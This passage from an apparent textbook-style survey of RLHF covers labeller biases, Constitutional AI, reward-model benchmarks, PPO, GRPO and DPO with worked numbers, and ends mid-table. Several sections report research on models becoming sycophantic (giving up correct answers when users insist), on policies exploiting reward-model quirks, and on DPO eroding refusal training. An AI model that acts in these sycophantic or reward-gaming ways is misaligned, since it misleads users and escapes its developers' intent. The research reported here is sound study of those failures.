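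A broader sample of labellers is not enough if the answers they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, labellers can't express a preference for religious ones.

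Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, who chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as tradition or individual freedom. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. The models' English answers clustered around secular and individualistic values, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people. For most prompts, none of four answers sampled from the same model expressed traditional values. The researchers had picked these prompts and answers to bring out differences in values, so the mismatch is probably smaller for practical questions, such as how to use a spreadsheet.

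Prompting a model to write four answers that reflect diverse values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Tuning on comparisons of such answers taught models preferences that they had failed to learn from PRISM, even though PRISM's answers came from 21 models.

The evidence is less clear on which groups finished reward models favour. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven open reward models from 2023 to score the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, and compared the scores with how 60 demographic groups had answered. The ranking of groups by how well they matched was broadly similar across the models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South with less formal education. This is hard to reconcile with the secular, individualistic answers that Zhang and colleagues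 found. But the studies tested different kinds of model, and scoring bare survey options is very different from scoring chatbot answers, which is what reward models are normally used for.

### Labellers' habits

Labellers also share habits that have little to do with their values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data, including favouring longer answers and fluent but wrong ones. Length had already inflated the results of the early work on summaries. Kirk and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models to keep to 50 words. Longer answers still got higher ratings, as did answers with numbered lists and those that ended with a question, while refusals got lower ratings. Together, these features explained only 6% of the variation in ratings.

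Small biases still matter, because the policy can exploit any feature that reliably raises the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how labellers' preference for agreement can carry over into the reward.

Some of a model's habits come from the instructions given to labellers. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed several possibilities. In fact, the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. The researchers suspect that labellers had rewarded hedging and the reward model had learned to do the same.

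Inconsistent labellers can also bias the results. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset of people's ratings of how harmful prompts were, and found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The effect could be smaller when people compare answers instead of rating harm, and the researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They did not test whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

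Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many labellers' judgements in the same direction, so averaging the judgements would not remove the effect. They propose tests of this idea but do not yet have evidence for it.

### Feedback from models and written principles

Human comparisons are also expensive. Lambert estimates that a preference dataset costs between $100,000 and $1 million, more than most open projects can afford. Developers therefore increasingly use a language model to label comparisons according to written principles.

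This approach began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer, and called it a constitution. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, used a principle to criticise its answers, and rewrote them. The team then trained the model on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, the tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and another model judged which one better satisfied a principle drawn at random from the list. These judgements replaced human comparisons for harmlessness, but the team still used human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model on both kinds of comparison and used it for reinforcement learning as usual.

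Labellers can still interpret a general principle differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Rubrics reduce this ambiguity by listing what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain. For a question about sudden chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising the person to call an ambulance, 2 for listing other warning signs and 1 for using plain language. A model checks each item, and an answer that meets the first and last scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), from researchers at Scale AI, used such scores directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, with no reward model trained on comparisons.

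Companies have also begun to publish longer descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI released its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which explains the reasons for the behaviour it describes. Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers.

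Written principles fix some of the problems with human comparisons. Anyone can read them and object to them, whereas the standard behind thousands of individual choices is hard to see. Developers who change a principle can have a model relabel the data within days, without the fatigue that affects human annotators. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method for deriving principles from existing comparisons, which can reveal hidden biases in the data.

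Somebody still has to write the principles and decide whose preferences count. In the PRISM survey, nearly everyone wanted a chatbot to be factual, fluent and helpful, and rated these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 for importance on average. Ratings for reflecting the respondent's own values varied widely around an average of 54. A constitution that requires accuracy is therefore likely to have broad support, but its writers have to take sides on much else. What people said in the survey was also only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer, so principles that people endorse may not lead to answers they like.

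The labelling model also has its own biases, which can be harder to notice than disagreement between people because the model applies them consistently. It can only compare the answers it is given, so if they are all alike, its comparisons will be as uninformative as a person's.

### Whether a better reward model makes a better assistant

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it gives the best of several answers the highest score. This takes much less compute than training a policy with the reward model, but it is only useful if the results predict how good the policy will be.

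The first widely used test, RewardBench, became a poor guide as reward models improved. According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top models' scores on it were negatively correlated with the quality of the policies trained with them. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder replacement, *RewardBench 2*, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, maths, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". In a further set, each prompt has several equally good answers. For example, if the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, without strongly favouring red over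 green.

The best model tested scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. A second training pass through the comparisons sometimes helped, although the standard advice had been to stop after one.

Malik and colleagues then checked what these scores predict, starting with best-of-n, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. They had the same SFT model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and let 113 reward models choose among them. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers it chose.

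RewardBench 2 scores were much less informative for reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same SFT model with PPO against 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies, which averaged around 60 on nine benchmarks, compared with 54.1 for the starting model. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. They had been built on a different model from the policy or had learned from comparisons on different prompts.

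A likely reason is that best-of-n only uses the reward model to choose among answers that the SFT model already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which may begin to write answers unlike any that the reward model has learned to score. Malik and colleagues also cite work by Razin and others showing that a reward model can rank answers correctly and still train a policy poorly if it gives all the answers nearly the same score, because the policy then has little to learn from. Malik and colleagues advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model instead of downloading the reward model itself.

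Most of these tests have right answers, and so do most of the benchmarks used to judge the result. Tests of personal taste are much less predictive. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models match individual users' preferences. The best had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Neither of the other two had a correlation above 0.15.

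## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

Once developers have a reward model, they can train the policy without further human judgements. For this stage, Ouyang and colleagues used only prompts from customers, with no human labels.

### One training step

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, keeps four models in memory and trains two of them.

| Model | What it does | Does it change during training? |
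|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes |
| Reference model | Gives the probability of each token before reinforcement learning | No |
| Reward model | Scores the finished answer | No |
| Value model | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | Yes |

For the largest InstructGPT model, the policy and reference models each had 175 billion parameters, and the reward and value models each had 6 billion. The value model began as a copy of the reward model.

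A step starts with a prompt, such as a request to explain the tides to a child. The policy generates an answer, drawing each token at random from its probabilities. The reward model takes the prompt and the answer and outputs a score, say 1.5.

The software then computes the KL penalty by comparing the answer's probability under the policy and the reference model. If the log-probability is −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference model, the log-ratio is 5. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so the penalty is 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and the net reward is 1.4. The software applies the penalty token by token. A token with a probability of 0.4 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference model adds 0.02 × ln 2, or about 0.014, to the penalty.

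A net reward of 1.4 might be poor for an easy prompt and excellent for a hard one, so the algorithm compares it with the reward predicted by the value model. If the value model predicted 1.0 before the answer began, the answer did 0.4 better than expected, and this difference is called the advantage.

The value model makes a new prediction at every token, so different parts of an answer can get different amounts of credit. Suppose its prediction rises to 1.3 once the answer compares the tides to water sloshing in a bath. If we ignore the small penalties, the tokens up to that point have an advantage of about 0.4, and those after it only 0.1, because a good score was already likely by then. Most implementations refine this estimate by combining predictions from several tokens.

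The algorithm then updates the policy. For each token, it finds the direction to move the parameters that makes the token more probable, and multiplies it by the advantage. This is the same update as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), except that the policy wrote the answer itself and the advantage sets the update's size and sign. The token becomes more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A separate update improves the value model's predictions.

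### Clipping

Writing answers is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. Ouyang and colleagues had the policy write 512 answers at a time, split them into eight groups of 64, and made one update per group. After the first update, the policy is no longer quite the model that wrote the answers. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote it. For a token with advantage A, it maximizes

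min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and its advantage is 0.4, the objective rises from 0.40 to 0.48 as the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.12. Above 0.12 it stays at 0.48, so it provides no gradient to raise the probability further. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the probability falls below 0.08.

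As Lambert explains, clipping removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. Suppose the advantage is positive but updates for other tokens have lowered this token's probability to 0.05. The unclipped term is then the minimum, so PPO still pushes the probability up.

Clipping discourages large changes to the policy within one batch, but many small changes in the same direction could still add up over a full training run, which for InstructGPT was about 256,000 answers, or 500 batches. The KL penalty limits this drift by penalizing the policy's total distance from the reference model.

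### The objective and its optimum

Leaving aside how PPO gets there, the training tries to maximize the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over answers that the policy writes. For a single prompt, we can find the best possible policy exactly. First, write both terms as one sum over all possible answers:

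J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · [ r(x, y) − β ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Since r equals β ln e^(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y | x) · ln[ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

This looks like a KL divergence, but the terms in the denominator do not generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

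The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*, which is calculated by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the same formula.

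Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the three products are 0.6, 0.3 × e = 0.815 and 0.1 × e² = 0.739. Dividing each by their sum, 2.154, gives the new probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A smaller β shifts more of the probability to C.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
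| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With β = 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds against another by e, about 2.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer are also e to 1. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by e⁵⁰, which over a 100-token answer is a factor of only 1.65 per token.

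The formula also shows why β can't be too small. Suppose all ordinary answers to a prompt score 0, and the reward model mistakenly gives 10 to a bizarre answer that the reference model writes once in a million times. With β = 1, the best policy gives the bizarre answer about 2% of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 99.8% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues varied β, labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β = 0, which removes the penalty, and with β = 2, which allows little change. Values of 0.01 to 0.02 worked best.

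### The alignment tax

PPO made labellers like InstructGPT's answers more, but it made the model worse at several standard language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax, and worried that it would give people a reason to use capable models that had not been trained this way. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, which were shown a few worked examples before each question.

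| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage, often with numbers) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy in the last column was to continue some pretraining during reinforcement learning. For every answer the policy wrote, it also trained on eight pieces of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. This added a third term to the objective, γ times the log-probability of that text, with γ = 27.8. The change recovered most of the losses, although scores on DROP and translation stayed below GPT-3's. It hardly affected how much labellers liked the answers. The models that OpenAI called InstructGPT were trained with this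 term.

The extra pretraining updates doubled the training time and seem to have reduced truthfulness slightly. In one version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of answers were both true and informative after PPO alone and 69% after PPO with pretraining updates, compared with 25% for GPT-3.

A stronger KL penalty was a simpler remedy, but it did not work. The researchers tried values of β up to 2, a hundred times the usual one, on the model with 1.3 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP scores never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, which are much less varied than pretraining text. It can keep the policy close to the reference model on customers' requests while the policy still changes on reading comprehension tests.

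### Best-of-n

With best-of-n, developers can use a reward model without reinforcement learning. The SFT model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Neither model's parameters change.

With the three answers from before and n = 4, the user sees A only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.6⁴ = 0.13. The user sees C if at least one sample is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. That leaves 0.53 for B. The average reward is 1.21 and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.52. The best policy for β = 0.75 has almost the same divergence, 0.53, and an average reward of 1.26. In this example, best-of-4 gets close to the highest average reward possible at that divergence.

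Every request takes extra compute, because the model has to write n answers to deliver one. With n = 16, the chance that at least one of them is C rises to 81%, but an answer that the model writes once in a million times will almost never appear.

Developers can avoid the repeated computation by fine-tuning the model on the highest-scoring answers, a method known as rejection sampling. Lambert calls it the most basic RLHF technique. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a version of it for R1, its 2025 reasoning model. After a long run of reinforcement learning, the company sampled and filtered the model's answers to build a dataset of about 800,000 examples, three quarters of them reasoning problems. It then used the dataset for another round of SFT.

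### Replacing the value model

The value model is one of the most awkward parts of PPO because it is another large network to store and train, and Lambert notes that researchers have no established best practice for training one from a language model. Newer algorithms drop the value model and instead measure each answer against other answers the policy writes to the same prompt.

One of these, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), sets an answer's advantage to its reward minus the average reward of the other answers. Another, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from DeepSeek. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the standard deviation:

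A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a maths problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one solution is correct, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are correct, the correct solutions get 1 and the wrong ones get −1. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

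Dividing by the standard deviation triples the advantages when one solution in eight is correct, but only doubles them when four are. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division to remove this bias. Lambert points out that this may be a drawback, because the model may need the extra weight to learn from a hard problem it has solved only once.

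GRPO otherwise keeps PPO's clipped objective, though it usually applies the KL penalty in the loss instead of in the reward. Unlike PPO, it does not assign credit to individual tokens, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in a wrong step that the model later corrected.

Clipping individual tokens can cause problems in long answers. Once a token's ratio leaves the allowed range in the direction training is pushing it, the token stops contributing to the update, even if it begins an important reasoning step. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) therefore uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 100-token answer becomes three times as probable and the rest stay the same, GSPO's ratio is only about 1.01.

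### Combining preferences with checks of correctness

GRPO spread alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. RLVR only works for tasks such as maths and code, so developers of general assistants still need preferences, which they combine with RLVR in several ways.

The simplest approach is to use the methods one after the other. Lambert describes three stages in the Tülu 3 recipe: SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs of answers, and a short run of RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. The last stage improved the model's maths while preserving its other abilities.

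DeepSeek's recipe for R1 also combines the two in a single stage, a final round of reinforcement learning after the rejection sampling described above. This round used correctness checks for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. GRPO suits such mixtures because it compares each answer only with others to the same prompt. Developers can therefore combine a checker that gives 0 or 1 with a reward model that scores from −5 to 5 without first putting them on a common scale.

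In the newer pipelines that distil several specialists into one model, each specialist starts from a shared SFT model and gets its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. GLM-5, by contrast, went through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

The KL penalty has become less common, and many developers of reasoning models now turn it off. That may be safer when a program checks the answers than when a reward model scores them, because the program is less likely to give a strange answer a high score by mistake.

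### On-policy training and forgetting

A model can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which is called forgetting. Two teams compared reinforcement learning with SFT and found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, even without the penalty.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on maths, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Because settings such as the learning rate affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models each with GRPO and SFT and compared the best trade-offs from each method. As the GRPO language models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. The SFT models did about as well on the new tasks only by losing much of their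 old ability, most of all in maths.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning finds a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. Suppose that A in the earlier example is wrong and that B and C are both correct. A model that drops A and keeps the relative odds of B and C gives B 75% of the time and C 25%, with a KL divergence of 0.92 from where it started. If the demonstrations always contain C, SFT moves the model towards giving only C, with a divergence of 2.30. Both models are always right, but the second has changed more than necessary. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with such rewards converges to the correct policy with the smallest divergence. Real neural networks don't meet all the proof's conditions.

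To test the idea, they trained a small network to answer with any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, then measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. Its KL divergence from the original network on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. In the digit task, the researchers could also work out which correct labels were closest to the network's existing guesses. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from ending up close to the original model, which SFT can also do with the right data.

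Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Retaining by Doing*, using three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT models learned from correct answers by a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The GRPO models got a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the task used for training and the average change on the other tasks, which included maths and safety tests.

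| Model and task | SFT: this task | SFT: other tasks | GRPO: this task | GRPO: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
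| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

The models' ability to chat followed the same pattern. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, the Llama model had a win rate of 41.6% against GPT-4 before it was trained on Countdown. After training, its win rate was 42.0% with GRPO and 0% with SFT.

Both teams conclude that on-policy data, the model's own current answers, accounts for most of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model trained only on its own correct answers, as it produced them, forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers. An offline method that contrasted right and wrong answers from other sources behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues ruled out the KL penalty as the main cause, since removing it made little difference except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

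The data need not come from the latest version of the model. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on answers the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. This takes much less compute than generating answers at every update.

The teams disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across the smaller models they checked. On the knowledge task, a one-billion-parameter Llama model diverged less when trained on its own initial answers than on the larger model's, yet it forgot more. GRPO consistently combined low divergence with little forgetting, but divergence did not reliably predict which of the two kinds of SFT would cause more forgetting.

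Neither team trained language models on human preferences, and InstructGPT's results suggest the opposite. On SQuADv2, DROP and translation, PPO without pretraining updates scored 8 to 14 points below SFT, although it too trained on the policy's own answers. The comparison is not controlled, because the two methods used different data and PPO started from a model that had already had some SFT. But the kind of reward could also matter. Once all of the policy's answers to a problem are correct, a checker's reward no longer pushes the policy to change. A reward model nearly always scores some answers above others, so the policy can keep changing for as long as training continues.

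## Direct preference optimization without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO keeps four models in memory and generates new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the method from the same objective that PPO maximizes. Many open projects soon adopted it.

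### Solving for the reward

The best policy for a given reward multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and divides by the normalizing constant Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around to find the reward for which a given policy would be best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β ln[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same β ln Z(x). It cancels when we subtract one from the other:

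P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β ln[ π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β ln[ π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

In the earlier example, answers A, B and C had rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the best policy for β = 1 changed their probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability, calculated before rounding, are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77 below the true reward, because ln Z is 0.77, but the differences between them equal the differences between the true rewards.

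Everything on the right-hand side is now a probability that a language model can compute. Developers can therefore put the policy they are training in place of π* and adjust it until its predictions fit the labellers' choices. The loss for one comparison is

L = −ln σ( β ln[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β ln[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

The loss is low when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference model, much more than that of the rejected one. It is the same as the reward model's loss, except that β times the log-ratio replaces the score. Rafailov and colleagues call β times the log-ratio the implicit reward. They proved that, under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect comparisons between answers to that prompt.

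### One update in numbers

Suppose β = 0.1. At the start the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Some time later, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 2 against the reference model and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 3. The margin is

0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5

The predicted preference is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47.

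The next update raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's. Both changes are scaled by β times one minus the predicted preference, here 0.1 × 0.38 = 0.038. If the policy had ranked the pair in the wrong order, with a margin of −0.5, the scaling factor would be 0.062. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

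The formula also shows how β limits the policy's movement. A predicted preference of 95% requires a margin of 2.9, so the two log-ratios have to differ by 29 when β = 0.1 but by only 5.9 when β = 0.5.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected answer's by 7, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss again 0.47. Both answers have become less likely, so other answers must have become more likely, but the comparison gives no information about which ones.

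Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it with a single prompt, a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. When they trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Displacement can also be harmless, for instance when probability shifts from "Yes" to "yes".

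Their explanation is based on the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens, which tend to be similar for tokens with similar meanings. The update moves the model towards the vector for "No" and away from the vector for "Never". The components these vectors share largely cancel, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning. The same problem occurs with longer answers when the model's internal representations of them are similar.

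The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. Pairs of similar responses are common because of the way developers now generate preference data, according to *DPO-Shift* (2025).

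*Olmo 3* reports a related problem. The team updated an older pipeline, in which several models answer each prompt and GPT picks the best answer, with better models throughout. Training on the new data gave an average of 55.4 on nine benchmarks, against 55.5 with the old data. The team suspects that the answers had all become too good to differ much. Including weak models and always using the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average to 57.4. Adding pairs that set answers from Qwen3 32B against those from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B raised it to 60.4, compared with 51.9 before DPO.

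### Overoptimisation and three variants

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but the policy can still overfit to accidental features of the comparisons. When the Olmo team varied the number of training pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then leveled off or fell. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, kept improving beyond that point. The team therefore tunes the amount of preference data.

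Length is one such accidental feature. In a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The Olmo team limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data. The limit lowered some maths scores after DPO, but the team preferred the shorter answers, and the model was better after reinforcement learning.

Part of the problem is the loss itself. If labellers always prefer one answer to another, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows without limit. The policy that minimizes the loss would never give the rejected answer, whatever the value of β. Most datasets have one label per pair, so every preference looks unanimous. IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the loss with a squared error around a target gap of 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, which is the gap in the worked example, so IPO would leave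 that gap unchanged while DPO would keep widening it. IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement, though. Razin and colleagues repeated their one-token experiments with it and got similar results.

SimPO (simple preference optimization) adjusts for answer length and removes the reference model, which saves memory and compute. DPO's implicit reward adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in an answer, so if each token's log-ratio is 0.01, a 20-token answer gets a reward of 0.2β and a 200-token answer gets 2β. SimPO instead uses the policy's average log-probability per token and requires the preferred answer to lead by a set margin. It has no explicit penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

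KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) uses ratings of single answers instead of comparisons between pairs. For example, a chatbot user may click thumbs up or thumbs down on an answer without seeing an alternative. KTO raises the implicit reward of answers marked good and lowers that of answers marked bad, relative to a baseline that reflects how far the policy has moved overall from the reference model.

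### Learning from other models' answers

In open projects, other models often write the answers that all three methods train on, and the policy can pick up more from them than the developers intended. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often models abandon a correct answer to a factual question when the user insists that it is wrong. Olmo 3 7B did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

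The pairs from the two Qwen models were the main cause. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. DPO then teaches the student whatever distinguishes the first model from the second. One such difference here is that Qwen3 32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these pairs alone raised the student's rate to 35%. With the labels reversed, so that the 0.6B model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

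Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model giving up a right answer. SFT on the preferred answers raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did, while IPO, KTO, SimPO and three other contrastive methods raised it at least as much as DPO. The contrast within the Qwen pairs, which made them so useful on benchmarks, therefore also passed on the unwanted trait. Using answers from a mixed pool of models seems safer. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B, which used such a pool, slightly lowered the rate, but the rate more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models.

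### Fixed data or fresh answers

A fixed dataset also becomes outdated as the policy changes. The recorded answers become less like the policy's own, and the comparisons may concern mistakes it no longer makes. The usual remedy is iterative DPO, which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, describe as a loop in which the current policy writes new answers, a reward model ranks them, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the new policy starts the next round. In online DPO, a round can be as short as one update. Generating new pairs makes DPO less simple, because developers again need a reward model, or a program that checks answers, to label them.

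Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how much it helps to use answers generated during training. They started every run from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For chat, the model answered prompts from WildChat, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers to form a pair. For maths, a program picked one correct and one wrong solution. Offline DPO used answers generated before training began. Semi-online DPO updated the answer-generating model every 10 steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. They also trained models with GRPO. Language models judged the answers on two chat tests, AlpacaEval and the harder Arena-Hard.

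| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval (GPT-4 as judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o as judge) |
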